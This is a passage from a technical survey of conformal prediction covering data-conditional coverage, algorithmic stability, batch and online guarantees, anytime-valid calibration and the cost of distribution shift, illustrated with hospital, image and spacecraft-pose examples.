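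CV+ does have a data-conditional guarantee. If each of the K groups contains s cases, then with probability at least 1−δ over the labelled data,

miss rate ≤ 2α + √(2 ln(K/δ) / s).

The proof works because one model, fitted without the s cases in a group, scores all of them, so the scores within a group are independent, as in the split method. For a candidate answer, each group gives a p-value, roughly the share of its scores that are at least as large as the candidate's. CV+ in effect averages the K p-values, and the factor 2 arises because an average of valid p-values can fall below α with probability up to 2α.

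The second term shrinks slowly. With 10,000 labelled cases in five groups, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the limit on the miss rate is 26.8%. With 500 cases in 20 groups, it is 89%. The split method needs fewer cases for a stricter guarantee, so any argument for CV+ has to rest on how it performs in practice.

*Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (Cheng, Liang and Barber, 2026) presents a different method, rolling conformal prediction, designed for models that train on a stream of data. The current model scores each new labelled case before training on it. To test a candidate answer, the method compares its score with that of each past case, computing both scores with the model as it stood just before that case arrived. It rejects the candidate if the candidate has the worse score in at least (1−α)(n+1) of the n comparisons.

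The method never scores a case with a model trained on that case. It needs only one pass of training, though it must keep or recompute the earlier models. Cheng and colleagues prove marginal coverage of at least 1−2α for any training procedure. For independent draws, they also prove that, with high probability, data-conditional coverage is about the same level simultaneously at all times.

### What happens with an ordinary algorithm

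Bian and Barber simulated linear regression to see whether the problem arises outside the clock example. They ran 200 trials per setting, each with 500 labelled cases and 125, 250, 500 or 1,000 inputs per case. They fitted ridge regression with a penalty of 0.0001, which barely restrains the coefficients. The target miss rate was 10%, and they estimated each data set's actual rate on 1,000 further cases. The split method trained on 250 cases and calibrated on the other 250, and CV+ used 20 groups.

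With 125, 250 and 1,000 inputs, all four methods had miss rates close to 10%. With 500 inputs, the miss rates of the full method and jackknife+ varied widely between data sets and were well above 10% on a large share of them. The split method's miss rate stayed near 10% in every setting. CV+ had a miss rate far below 10% with 500 inputs, so its intervals were wider than necessary.

Full conformal prediction's coverage becomes unreliable when the model has about as many coefficients as training cases. The model can then fit the data almost exactly, but its coefficients change greatly when a single case changes. The split method trains on 250 cases, so its model becomes just as unstable at 250 inputs. However, it calibrates after the model is fixed, so the instability widens the intervals without making their coverage unreliable.

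This example is more worrying than the clock because the data are simple and the algorithm is standard. It is still a special case, since a data analyst would normally choose a larger penalty, and the problem vanished when there were twice as many inputs as cases. The failures occurred exactly where the algorithm was unstable, which led Bian and Barber to conjecture that stability might be enough to restore the guarantee.

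### Stability restores the guarantee

*Algorithmic stability* means that a fitted model's predictions barely change when a few training cases are added, removed or replaced. Liang and Barber (2025), in *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods*, confirmed the conjecture. Their measure of stability for full conformal prediction compares a model fitted to n+1 cases with a model fitted to the same cases plus h−1 more. The measure, β, is the average absolute difference between the two models' predictions for a case in both data sets.

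They also enlarge the prediction set slightly, by adding a small margin γ to the threshold. Let ρ be the cube root of 2β/γ. Then, with probability at least 1−3δ−ρ over the labelled data,

miss rate < α + 3√( ln(1/δ) / (2 min(n, h)) ) + 2ρ.

The user may choose any h. A large h makes the square root small, but adding more cases also changes the predictions more, which raises β and therefore ρ. The guarantee is close to 1−α if some large h leaves the predictions nearly unchanged.

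The idea of the proof is to find a substitute for the single fixed model of the split method:

1. Imagine h future patients in addition to the n labelled ones. Given the labelled data, their outcomes are independent, so if h is large, the share of them that the prediction sets miss is close to the true miss rate.
2. Fit one reference model to all n+h patients. The algorithm ignores their order, so the h future patients' errors are like a random sample from the full list of errors. Large errors are therefore about as common among the future patients as among the labelled ones.
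3. The actual method never uses the reference model. For each future patient, it fits a model to the n labelled cases and that patient. If the algorithm is stable, the predictions of the two models are nearly the same, and the margin γ absorbs the difference for most cases.

The clock algorithm fails in step 3 because adding even one patient moves the hand to a new position, and predictions jump between 0 and 60 days.

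The theorem explains when the full method is reliable, but its limits are too loose for a hospital to use in setting a margin. With n = 1,000, α = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the limit on the miss rate is 23.6% even if the predictions do not change at all, compared with 11.59% for the split method with 1,000 calibration cases. Keeping ρ down to 0.01 with a margin of half a day would require an algorithm whose predictions of length of stay change by less than a fortieth of a second on average. The true coverage of a stable algorithm is probably much better than these limits suggest, because the proof uses general inequalities at several steps.

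Some common algorithms are provably stable. Liang and Barber show that, for h up to n, adding h cases changes ridge regression's predictions by at most a constant times √h/n. The constant grows quickly as the penalty approaches zero, which fits the failure in the simulation. For nearest-neighbour prediction, which averages the answers of the most similar cases, the upper bound is proportional to h/(n+h). They also trained four algorithms on 500 cases and measured how the predictions changed when up to 25 more were added. For ridge regression, decision trees and random forests (averages of many decision trees), adding h cases changed the predictions by much less than h times the effect of adding one. For nearest neighbours, the change was nearly h times that effect.

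Amann, Leeb and Steinberger (2023), in *Uncertainty quantification via cross-validation and its variants under algorithmic stability*, reached a similar result for jackknife+, CV+ and their older versions, the jackknife and CV. If the algorithm is stable and its errors stay bounded in probability, the chance that data-conditional coverage falls noticeably short of the target goes to zero as the number of cases, n, grows. The number of inputs may grow with n. For the jackknife, which centres its interval on the prediction of the model fitted to all cases, they also prove that stability is essentially necessary for algorithms whose errors are not too heavy-tailed.

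Liang and Barber could remove the enlargement by γ for jackknife+ if the answers have a smooth enough distribution, but not for full conformal prediction, whose prediction set may consist of several pieces. Amann (2025), in *Conditional validity and a fast approximation formula of full conformal prediction sets*, showed that large samples make the enlargement unnecessary for the full method too, under certain conditions. If the scores are stable and bounded in probability, and their distribution has a bounded density, the coverage of the full conformal set without the enlargement converges to 1−α, so the set is neither too small nor needlessly large. This holds for all values of α at once, so the user may choose α after looking at the data.

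### Can a user check that an algorithm is stable?

Stability has been proved only for fairly simple algorithms, and it is hard to establish for others by testing. Kim and Barber (2021), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, studied tests that run an algorithm on chosen data sets without using any knowledge of its inner workings. Such a test might refit the algorithm many times with a few cases changed and compare the predictions. They proved that, without assumptions on the algorithm or the data, any such test that rarely certifies an unstable algorithm will also rarely certify a stable one, unless the user has far more data than the n cases for which stability matters.

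Algorithmic stability is hard to verify because an algorithm can behave well on every data set that the user tries and badly on others that are just as likely to occur. An earlier result covered data with infinitely many possible values, such as real numbers. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (2024) extends it to data of any kind, including categories, and concludes that with limited data, exhaustive search is essentially the only test that is always valid. A hospital with 200 records could not carry out such a search.

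A user can, however, make an algorithm more stable by *bagging*, which fits it to many random subsamples of the data and averages the predictions, so that no single case has much influence on the result. *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (2023) shows that this gives any algorithm a known degree of stability. Liang and Barber extend the result to the addition of h cases. If the predictions lie between 0 and 1 and each subsample contains half of the n cases, the predictions change on average by at most about √(h/(4n)), plus a term that shrinks as the number of subsamples grows. Bagging requires more computation, since the full method has to repeat all of these fits for every new case and every candidate.

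| Method | Model fits | Marginal coverage | Data-conditional coverage for any algorithm, with high probability | The same for a stable algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 1 | at least 1−α | close to 1−α | close to 1−α |
| Full | one for each new case and candidate | at least 1−α | no guarantee | close to 1−α |
| Jackknife+ | n | at least 1−2α | no guarantee | close to 1−α |
| CV+ | K | at least 1−2α−√(2/n) | close to 1−2α if the groups are large | close to 1−α if K is also large |
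| Rolling | one pass of training | at least 1−2α | close to 1−2α | closer to 1−α |

### When the full method is worth its cost

With the split method, the hospital trains on 100 of its 200 records and calibrates on the other 100. By the Beta law, the coverage of its margin then has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Full conformal prediction trains on all 200 records and compares the new score with 200 others. If the algorithm is stable, the standard deviation should be close to the 2.1 points of a calibration set of 200, although no exact law establishes this. The gain over the split method is largest when labelled cases are expensive and the model still improves noticeably with more data.

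Drug discovery is one such field. *Comparing Performance of Different Inductive and Transductive Conformal Predictors Relevant to Drug Discovery* (Carlsson, Bendtsen and Ahlberg, 2017) tested several variants on data about which chemicals cause mutations and on other sets of compounds. The full method came closest to its target error rate.

Engineers who replace a slow simulation with a fast approximation are in a similar position, because each labelled case requires a run of the simulator. In *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions*, Hatstatt, Zhu and Sudret (2026) used polynomial approximations with coefficients fitted by ordinary least squares. For these models, a short formula gives the effect of adding one case, so the program need not refit from scratch. As with ridge regression, it also need not try candidate labels one by one, because each end of the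 interval has at most n possible values.

In one test, Hatstatt and colleagues fitted a polynomial with 56 coefficients to 200 runs of a standard test function and repeated this for 100 sets of runs. Both the full method and jackknife+ met their coverage guarantees. However, there were more than three times as many runs as coefficients, and the simulation with 500 cases and 125 inputs had a similar ratio. Hatstatt and colleagues warn that the data-conditional guarantee could weaken considerably when the number of cases is close to the number of coefficients.

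Image classification with many labels long seemed out of reach for the full method. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes, so each new image requires 1,000 fits. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026), in *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, estimate that this would take about 500 seconds per image with the usual iterative training. They reduced it in two steps:

1. They kept a large pretrained network fixed and refitted only a simple linear classifier on top of it, using a formula that updates the classifier when one image is added. This took about 0.33 seconds per image.
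2. They first ran a cheap conformal predictor, with an allowed miss rate of 0.5%, to discard labels that were clearly wrong. The full method then tested only the remaining labels, at a miss rate of α − 0.5%. This took about 0.03 seconds.

The miss rates of the two stages sum to at most α, so the combination keeps the marginal guarantee. The first stage needs no separate data, because its scores come from the network before it was fitted to these images.

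The comparison used 11 image collections, with 16 labelled images per class on average and 50 random draws of the labelled images. The split method used half of the labelled images to fit its classifier and half to calibrate. For a 90% coverage target, the full and split methods both produced sets of 2.2 labels on average. The full method had a smaller median (1.8 against 2.1) and gave a single label for more of the images (69.3% against 64.0%), but its sets for difficult images were larger.

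The full method's coverage varied less between draws than the split method's. Its spread was close to that of a method that calibrates on all the images, while the split method's was about 20% larger than that method's. The practical benefit was smaller than this difference suggests. Coverage was at least 89.5% in 77.6% of the full method's draws and 77.1% of the split method's. The gap was small partly because the split method's average coverage was slightly higher. The two-stage version reached 89.5% coverage in 81.8% of draws, but its average coverage is also slightly above 90%, because the misses of its two stages overlap.

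These results show that full conformal prediction can have steady data-conditional coverage at a realistic scale when one extra image hardly affects the algorithm, but they do not guarantee it. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu acknowledge that even the marginal guarantee does not strictly hold for their fast classifier, because it computes one stabilising term from the labelled images without the new one. The difference from the exact calculation was negligible in their tests, though average coverage fell slightly below the target with only four labelled images per class.

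Amann gives another way to reduce computation for numerical answers, but it also loses the marginal guarantee. His shortcut computes the threshold once, from the labelled data alone, and refits the model only to score the candidates for the new case. For ridge regression it needs no refitting. For other algorithms whose score falls and then rises as the candidate increases, a search finds the ends of the interval quickly. If the interval lies within 32 days of zero, the search needs at most 47 fits to locate both ends to within about 45 minutes. For a stable algorithm, the shortcut has the same data-conditional coverage as the full method in large samples.

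The full method therefore suits users who have few labelled cases and a model that is quick to refit and that they have good reason to think is stable, such as ridge regression with a substantial penalty. Users who must state a limit on the long-run miss rate, with a known confidence and no assumption about the algorithm, need the split method or an additional test. Such a test is possible because the labelled data fix the rule that assigns a set to each new patient, so the binomial limit for held-out cases also applies to the full method. To show with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 90%, the hospital would need at least 29 fresh patients with no misses, and those 29 would have been enough to calibrate the split method.

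## What can be promised about a batch of predictions, or when true outcomes keep arriving?

A PAC guarantee limits a predictor's long-run miss rate, but a planner who expects ten patients this week wants to know about those ten. All ten get the same margin of 3.6 days, computed from nine calibration patients. If those nine happened to be easy to predict, all ten intervals are too narrow. The intervals therefore tend to succeed or fail together.

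The margin covers both of the next two patients exactly when the largest of the eleven errors comes from one of the nine calibration patients. Each of the eleven patients is equally likely to have the largest error, so the probability is 9/11, or 0.818. Two independent intervals with 90% coverage would both cover their patients with probability 0.81. For the next ten patients the gap is much wider, with a probability of 9/19 (0.474) for the shared margin and 0.349 for independent intervals.

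Weeks with no misses are more common than they would be if misses were independent, and so are weeks with many misses. The chance of five or more misses among the next ten patients is 2.2%, compared with 0.16% under independence. A miss is evidence that the margin is too small, so if the first new patient's interval misses, the chance that the second one misses rises from 10% to 2/11, or 18%.

### How many misses a batch will contain

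Marques F. (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, derives the exact distribution of the number of covered cases in a batch. Suppose the threshold is the k-th smallest of n calibration scores and that j of the first i new cases were covered. Then k + j of the n + i scores seen so far are at or below the threshold. The next score is equally likely to take any of n + i + 1 places in the sorted list, and k + j of these places count as covered, so

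probability that the next case is covered = (k + j)/(n + i + 1).

Multiplying these probabilities over a batch of m cases, and counting the orders in which j covered cases can occur, gives

P(j of m covered) = (m choose j) × n!/((k−1)!(n−k)!) × (k+j−1)!(n−k+m−j)!/(n+m)!.

This is the *beta-binomial distribution* with parameters k and n+1−k. The same distribution results from drawing a coverage rate from the Beta law and then tossing m coins that land on "covered" at that rate. (The theorem as printed rounds the second parameter, α(n+1), up. The proof rounds it down, which is correct.)

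With n calibration cases and a batch of m predictions, the share of covered cases in the batch has a standard deviation of about √(α(1−α)(1/n + 1/m)). The 1/n term reflects randomness in the calibration set, and the 1/m term randomness in the batch. With 1,000 calibration cases and a 90% target (α = 0.1), the standard deviation is 3.1 percentage points for a batch of 100 and 1.3 for a batch of 1,000. It stays above 0.9 points however large the batch, because the 1/n term does not depend on batch size.

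The beta-binomial law requires that scores never tie and that the calibration and batch scores are jointly exchangeable. Unlike the PAC proof, it does not require independent draws. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 archived records, labels a random 1,000 of them and predicts the labels of the rest. These draws are not independent, but the law is still exact for the 1,000 unlabelled records.

The law also determines how much stricter the threshold must be to limit the misses in a single batch. With 1,000 calibration cases, setting the threshold at the 916th smallest score keeps the long-run miss rate at or below 10% with 95% confidence, but there is still about an 11% chance of more than 100 misses among the next 1,000 patients. Reducing that chance to 5% requires the 922nd smallest score.

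Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain (2023), in *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores*, extend this from one threshold to all thresholds at once. The slots into which the new patients' errors fall have the same joint distribution as the colours drawn from a Pólya urn. The urn starts with ten balls of different colours, one for each of the ten slots that the nine calibration errors create, and each ball drawn is returned with another of the same colour. After one miss, two of the eleven balls have the colour for a miss, which gives the 2/11 above.

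Gazin and colleagues use the urn to derive an upper limit on the share of misses in the batch that holds for every α simultaneously. For 1,000 calibration cases and a batch of 1,000, the share is at most α plus 6.8 percentage points, with 95% confidence. At α = 10% alone, the beta-binomial law gives a lower limit for the ordinary threshold, 12.3% instead of 16.8%. Gazin and colleagues note that simulating the urn gives a tighter simultaneous limit than their formula.

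The looser limit still holds when the margin is chosen after looking at the data. A planner who can tolerate a margin of at most 2 days can use 2 days. Three of the nine calibration errors are larger than that, which corresponds to a level of (1+3)/10, or 40%. The simultaneous limit applies to that level too, though with nine calibration cases it is too loose to be useful.

When the whole batch is available at once, the model can also adapt to its inputs. Gazin and colleagues allow it to use the unlabelled inputs of both the calibration and batch cases, as long as the order of those cases doesn't affect the result. The resulting scores are exchangeable but not independent, which their theory covers. In a simulation, the input was recorded differently in the 5,000 training cases than in the 75 calibration and 75 batch cases. The adapted model gave much more accurate intervals than one that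 ignored the difference or one trained only on half of the calibration cases.

### Covering every case in the batch

Some users need every prediction in a batch to be right. A driver-assistance system that locates several objects at once can fail if it misses just one. With 1,000 calibration cases, the ordinary 90% threshold covers every case in a batch of 20 only 12% of the time.

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the allowed miss rate by the size of the batch. If each of 20 predictions misses with probability at most 0.5%, the chance of any miss is at most 10%, whether or not the misses are independent. With 1,000 calibration cases, the correction raises the threshold from the 901st score to the 996th, which makes the intervals about 70% wider if errors are normally distributed. The exact law gives the same threshold here, so the intervals are no wider than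 necessary.

The correction stops working for large batches, because even a threshold set at the largest of the n calibration scores covers all m new cases only with probability n/(n+m). At α = 0.1 and n = 1,000, this allows batches of up to 111 cases, or 100 with the Bonferroni version. For larger batches, every prediction set has to contain every possible answer. A hospital that wanted 90% confidence of covering all 1,000 admissions in a year would need at least 9,000 calibration patients.

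Vovk (2013), in *Transductive conformal predictors*, developed the full conformal version of this aim. The method assigns a candidate answer to every case in the batch and measures how badly the batch as a whole fits the labelled data. It then compares this score with the score of every other group of m cases that could have been the batch, and keeps the combination of answers unless its score is among the worst. If the batch's score is the largest individual score in it, the comparison has a closed form. When that largest score has rank t among all n+m, the p-value is

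1 − (t−1 choose m)/(n+m choose m),

because (t−1 choose m) of the possible groups lie entirely below rank t.

The computation grows quickly because the method has to test every combination of answers, and a five-digit postal code has 100,000. Vovk therefore compared it with the Bonferroni version on the 9,298 handwritten digits of the USPS data set, in batches of two with a 5% error limit. The two methods produced almost the same numbers of errors and ambiguous predictions. The Bonferroni version took about 1 hour and the exact method about 50 hours, and for batches of five only the Bonferroni version was practical. Vovk also suggests dividing the error limit unequally. For postal codes, he gives 0.5% to each of the first three digits, which determine the state, 1% to the fourth and 2.5% to the fifth.

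These methods become uninformative for large batches because they have too few calibration cases. *Fundamental bounds on efficiency-confidence trade-off for transductive conformal prediction* identifies a second obstacle for classification, which more data cannot remove. If the input does not fully determine the label, the number of label combinations in the prediction set must grow exponentially with the batch size m, roughly as e^(mH), where H is the *conditional entropy*, the average uncertainty about a label once the input is known. If the set grows at a slower exponential rate, the probability that it contains the true combination falls to zero as the batch grows. This bound applies even to a method given the true probability of every label.

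For example, suppose each case has two possible labels, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The smallest set that contains the true combination of labels 90% of the time has 3,130 members for 20 cases and about 3 × 10¹⁶ for 100 cases. Listing the most probable combinations gives these smallest sets, and the paper proves that this construction matches the bound up to lower-order terms. For 20 cases, the Bonferroni method allows an error rate of only 0.5% per case, so it must keep both labels every time, and its set contains all 1,048,576 combinations. If the input determines the label, H is zero and the bound does not force the set to grow.

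### When each true answer arrives before the next prediction

So far the hospital has calibrated once, but according to *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2008), the method was designed for an *online* setting. The user predicts one case, sees its true answer and adds it to the data before predicting the next. The errors are independent, even though successive predictions use almost the same data.

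The exact result needs a small change to the method, called *smoothing*. The p-value form of the method counts the scores at least as large as the candidate's. Smoothing still counts the larger scores in full, but multiplies the number of scores tied with the candidate's, including its own, by a random fraction between 0 and 1. With eleven scores and α = 0.1, the set then always misses if the new case has the largest score, and misses with probability 0.1 if it has the second largest. The overall probability of a miss is (1 + 0.1)/11, exactly 10%.

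The proof goes backwards in time:

1. Put the first N cases in a bag and forget the order in which they arrived. Exchangeability means that each one is equally likely to have come last.
2. Whether the last prediction was an error depends only on which case came last and on what else is in the bag, because the method ignores the order of the earlier cases. With smoothing, the probability of an error is exactly α, whatever the bag contains.
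3. Take the last case out and repeat the argument with the remaining N−1. The previous prediction was an error with probability α, whichever case came out first, and therefore whether or not the last prediction was an error.
4. Continue back to the first case. Each error has probability α regardless of the errors after it, so the errors are independent.

In the nine-patient example, if the margin stays fixed, a miss on the tenth patient raises the chance of a miss on the eleventh to 18%. If the hospital instead adds the tenth patient's error to its calibration set, it misses the eleventh patient only if that patient's error is the largest of the eleven. The chance of that is 1/11, whether or not the tenth patient was a miss.

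With smoothing and α = 0.1, the number of errors in 1,000 online predictions follows a binomial distribution with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 9.5. The long-run error rate is therefore α, with no need for a PAC statement or an allowance for an unlucky calibration draw. Without smoothing, errors are no more frequent. This holds for any algorithm that ignores the order of its data, including Bian and Barber's clock. Online, each new patient moves the clock's hand, so no hospital keeps a bad position.

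Vovk's overview of the early research, *Conformal prediction (old series of working papers)*, dates the proof that errors are independent to 2002 and notes that it also covers the inductive method. If the model stays fixed, updating the threshold only requires inserting one more score into a sorted list. Vovk's 2013 paper extends the result to batches, where an error means missing at least one case in the batch. Shafer and Vovk point out that errors are also independent for Ronald Fisher's 1935 prediction interval for normally distributed data. Nobody had noted this because textbook authors imagined a single prediction from each data set.

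Online validity does not make each prediction 90% certain. Given the hospital's current records, the next interval may have 84% or 95% coverage, and these deviations average out only as the records change. Shafer and Vovk illustrate this with classification, where a prediction set may be empty, and so certainly wrong, or contain every label, and so certainly right. They still think it useful to know that 95% of predictions will be correct.

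The online setting assumes that each true answer arrives before the next prediction. A hospital learns the length of a stay only at discharge, so a three-week stay delays the answer by three weeks. All predictions made between two updates use the same data, so their errors are no longer independent, as in a batch. The long-run error rate can still meet its target when most answers arrive late or never, according to later results by Nouretdinov, Ryabko and others that Vovk's overview reports. These results concern the limit of many predictions and don't restore the exact binomial distribution for the number of errors in the next 1,000.

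Delays that depend on the true outcome cause a different problem, because they bias the calibration set. In the hospital's first month of records, the patients already discharged are disproportionately those with short stays. If the hospital adds patients as they leave, short stays are overrepresented in the calibration set, and the margin may be too small for long ones. The hospital can avoid this by waiting until every patient admitted in a given week has left and then adding them all at once, but this makes the delay longer.

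### Calibration sets that keep growing

Many users recalibrate as new calibration cases arrive, then freeze the predictor and use it. Online validity doesn't protect them, because it concerns the average over a sequence of changing predictors and they keep only one. A PAC guarantee at a fixed n doesn't protect them either if they choose when to freeze it by looking at the results. A hospital that stops when the margin first falls below 3 days is likely to stop when its calibration errors happen to be small, much like a hospital that picks the model with the narrowest intervals.

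Scharfstein and Kuchibhotla (2026) prove in *Time-uniform conformal and PAC prediction* that marginal coverage of 1−α holds for every possible stopping rule exactly when the lowest coverage the predictor ever reaches, averaged over data streams, is at least 1−α. They simulated the ordinary split method, recalibrated after every observation, on 100 streams of 100,000 normally distributed observations each. The lowest coverage averaged 83.8% for a 90% target and 68.4% for an 80% target.

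The PAC version also fails over time. Its allowance at a given n is a fixed number of standard deviations, about 1.64 for δ = 5%. As cases accumulate, the calibration scores drift above and below their expected pattern, and by the law of the iterated logarithm this drift will exceed any fixed number of standard deviations again and again. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026) show in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* that, with probability 1, the miss rate therefore rises above α at infinitely many calibration sizes.

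An *anytime-valid* guarantee requires instead that

P( C(D) ≥ 1−α at every calibration size n ) ≥ 1−δ,

where D contains the first n cases. Hultberg and colleagues achieve it for independent draws by letting the safety allowance shrink slightly more slowly. For α up to one half, the threshold may leave at most a share α − γ of the calibration scores above it, where

γ = 1.44 √( α(1−α)h/n ) and h = 2 ln(1 + log₂(n/n₀)) + ln(π²/(6δ)).

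Here n₀ is the calibration size at which the method first gives a finite threshold. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 it is 66, compared with 29 for a PAC guarantee at a single n. The log₂ term grows extremely slowly and corrects for all the later looks at the data. The table compares the two guarantees at 90% coverage and 95% confidence. The widths assume normally distributed errors and are relative to the width of the interval that covers exactly 90%.

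| Calibration cases n | Threshold for this n only | Extra width | Anytime-valid threshold | Extra width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 188th | 12% | 195th | 32% |
| 1,000 | 916th | 5% | 936th | 12% |
| 10,000 | 9,050th | 1.5% | 9,120th | 4% |

The increase in the threshold is large for small calibration sets and modest for large ones. A user can reduce it by fixing a later starting point n₀ in advance, because the method then allocates none of δ to calibration sizes that nobody will use. With n₀ = 1,000, the threshold at 1,000 cases is the 926th score instead of the 936th. A hospital that plans exactly twelve recalibrations can more simply calibrate each time with a risk of δ/12. At 1,000 cases this puts the threshold between the 922nd and the 929th score, so the general formula gives a similar threshold without limiting the number of recalibrations.

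Hultberg and colleagues also prove that no allowance of this kind can shrink faster than √(ln ln n / n) and remain valid at all times, though better constants are still possible. On ImageNet photographs, with slightly more calibration images, their sets were as small as those from the fixed-n method.

Scharfstein and Kuchibhotla divide the allowed risk among the possible calibration sizes using weights the user chooses beforehand. Someone who expects to stop at around 100 cases can put most of the weight there. They give a PAC version and a version for the average. In the simulation above, the version for the average raised the mean lowest coverage from 83.8% to 89.0% for the 90% target and from 68.4% to 81.1% for the 80% target. The 89.0% is slightly below the theorem's guarantee. A few streams with very low coverage strongly affect this average, so 100 streams may be too few to measure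 it well.

Their second algorithm also lets the model keep learning. It divides time into periods that grow by a constant factor, such as doubling each time. At the start of each period it freezes the latest model and calibrates it on the cases that arrive afterwards, so no case calibrates a model that was trained on it. A newly frozen model has few calibration cases, which makes its intervals wide, so the algorithm also keeps the previous model and reports whichever set is smaller. The allowance accounts for choosing the smaller set.

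## Which assumptions about future data do these guarantees need?

Every guarantee so far assumes that future cases resemble the calibration cases, and marginal coverage requires the weakest form of this assumption. If a new case is exchangeable with the n calibration cases, it is covered with probability at least 1−α, however it is related to other future cases.

A guarantee that limits the number of misses in a batch of m new cases requires all m to be exchangeable with the calibration cases and with one another. Suppose a software fault copies one new patient's record ten times. Each copy is an ordinary draw from the population, so the margin from nine calibration patients covers it with probability 90%. But the margin covers either all ten copies or none, so it misses all ten with probability 10%. For ten different patients, that probability is about one in 92,000.

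The PAC guarantee needs a stronger assumption than joint exchangeability. Its proof assumes that the calibration cases and the future case are independent draws from one distribution. Suppose an archive holds exactly 1,001 records, and a hospital labels 1,000 of them at random and predicts the last. The records are jointly exchangeable, so the marginal guarantee and the batch law both hold. If the draws were independent, using the 916th smallest of the 1,000 scores as the threshold would give at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence. In this archive, however, the 1,000 labelled records determine which one is left, so data-conditional coverage is either 0 or 100%. It is 0 if the last record has one of the 85 largest scores, which happens with probability 85/1,001, or about 8.5%, more than the allowed 5%. Marques's result for exchangeable sequences that can go on indefinitely does not apply,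 because the archive has only 1,001 records.

Even exchangeability, the weakest of these assumptions, rules out many changes over time or between environments (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024, *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*). Conformal prediction is called "distribution-free" because the data may have any distribution, but that distribution has to stay the same.

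### What a change of distribution costs

The *total variation distance* d between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. For a given calibration set, "the prediction set covers the new case" is one such event, so a change of distribution can alter its probability by at most d. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, use this step in a proof. It gives

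coverage of future cases, given D ≥ C(D) − d,

where C(D) is the data-conditional coverage under the old distribution. Marginal coverage is therefore at least 1−α−d, and a PAC threshold gives coverage of at least 1−α−d with probability at least 1−δ.

For example, suppose a margin covers exactly 90% of a hospital's patients, and new discharge rules then lengthen the stays of one patient in twenty. If the margin covered all of those patients before the change and covers none of them after it, d is 0.05 and coverage falls to 85%. Calibrating on a million patients from before the change would estimate the old 90% threshold almost perfectly, but coverage after the change would still be 85%.

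If a hospital knew that d was at most 0.05, it could aim for a 5% miss rate in the old population. With 1,000 calibration cases and 95% confidence, this moves the threshold from the 916th to the 962nd smallest score. Hospitals rarely know d, though, and *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) describes estimating it as impractical without the two probability densities.

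The actual loss is often much smaller than d. Coverage depends only on the scores, so a change in inputs that the model ignores does not reduce it. Only whether a score is below the threshold matters, so *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) bounds the loss using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two distributions in the share of scores up to any one value. If a hospital rounds its calibration errors to the nearest hour but not its later ones, the total variation distance between them is 1, the maximum, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is tiny. A change can also raise coverage, for example when patients become easier to predict.

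### Calibrating on synthetic images of a spacecraft

*Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada, November 2026) measured the loss in a case where engineers cannot avoid it. A spacecraft that approaches another to repair or remove it has to estimate the other's position and orientation from camera images. Labelled images are available only as computer renderings, but the camera takes real photographs. The researchers trained and calibrated a network on renderings and tested it on photographs of a physical model. All the images come from the SPEED+ data set, which includes 6,740 photographs taken under diffuse light ("Lightbox") and 2,791 taken under a direct lamp ("Sunlamp").

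The network locates 11 points on the spacecraft, and the prediction set contains every position and orientation that puts all 11 points close enough to where the network found them. Sometimes no position and orientation fits and the set is empty, so the user at least knows something is wrong. Otherwise, a set that misses the true position and orientation looks normal, and the user gets no warning.

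They then changed only the calibration images. An image-translation model trained on unlabelled photographs made the renderings look like real photographs. The spacecraft's position in each image stayed the same, so the labels remained correct. The table gives the results for one such model, CycleGAN.

| Photographs | Target coverage | Calibration images | Covered | Empty set | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
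| Lightbox | 90% | renderings | 80.4% | 11.6% | 8.0% |
| Lightbox | 90% | translated renderings | 93.6% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| Sunlamp | 90% | renderings | 66.0% | 15.9% | 18.1% |
| Sunlamp | 90% | translated renderings | 92.9% | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| Lightbox | 80% | renderings | 31.2% | 27.5% | 41.3% |
| Lightbox | 80% | translated renderings | 92.8% | 5.0% | 2.2% |
| Sunlamp | 80% | renderings | 10.6% | 48.5% | 40.9% |
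| Sunlamp | 80% | translated renderings | 91.3% | 6.1% | 2.6% |

The loss of coverage depended heavily on the target level. At a 95% target, calibrating on renderings still gave more than 96% coverage on both sets of photographs. At 70%, coverage fell to 1.5% on the Sunlamp photographs, and silent failures reached 43.5% on the Lightbox ones. So adequate coverage at one level is no evidence of adequate coverage at another. The 70% result also implies that d is at least about 0.68 for the Sunlamp scores. With d at 0.68, the total variation limit guarantees only 22% coverage at the 90% target, far below the 66% observed.

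Translation restored coverage but made the regions less precise. In two example photographs with a 90% target, the regions around the 11 points had a median radius of about 11 pixels with renderings and 86 to 111 pixels with translated images. Chenni and colleagues stress that the repair has no formal guarantee. The remaining loss of coverage depends on how far the scores on translated images differ from those on real ones, which nobody can measure without labelled photographs. Their test also favoured the method, because the translation model was trained on the same kind of photographs used for testing.

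Coverage can fall even further on medical data. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of chronic kidney disease, four of five models met a 90% coverage target on test patients from the original data set. On a small cohort from a different hospital database, all five had coverage between 21% and 25%.

### Reweighting when only the inputs change

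Sometimes only the mix of cases changes, which statisticians call *covariate shift*. For example, a hospital may start to admit more elderly patients while the length of stay for any given kind of patient follows the same distribution as before. In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to restore marginal coverage by weighting the calibration cases. Each case's weight is the frequency of its input among future cases divided by the frequency of that input among calibration cases. The threshold is the smallest score for which the calibration cases with scores no higher than it hold at least a share 1−α of the total weight, which includes the weight of the new case.

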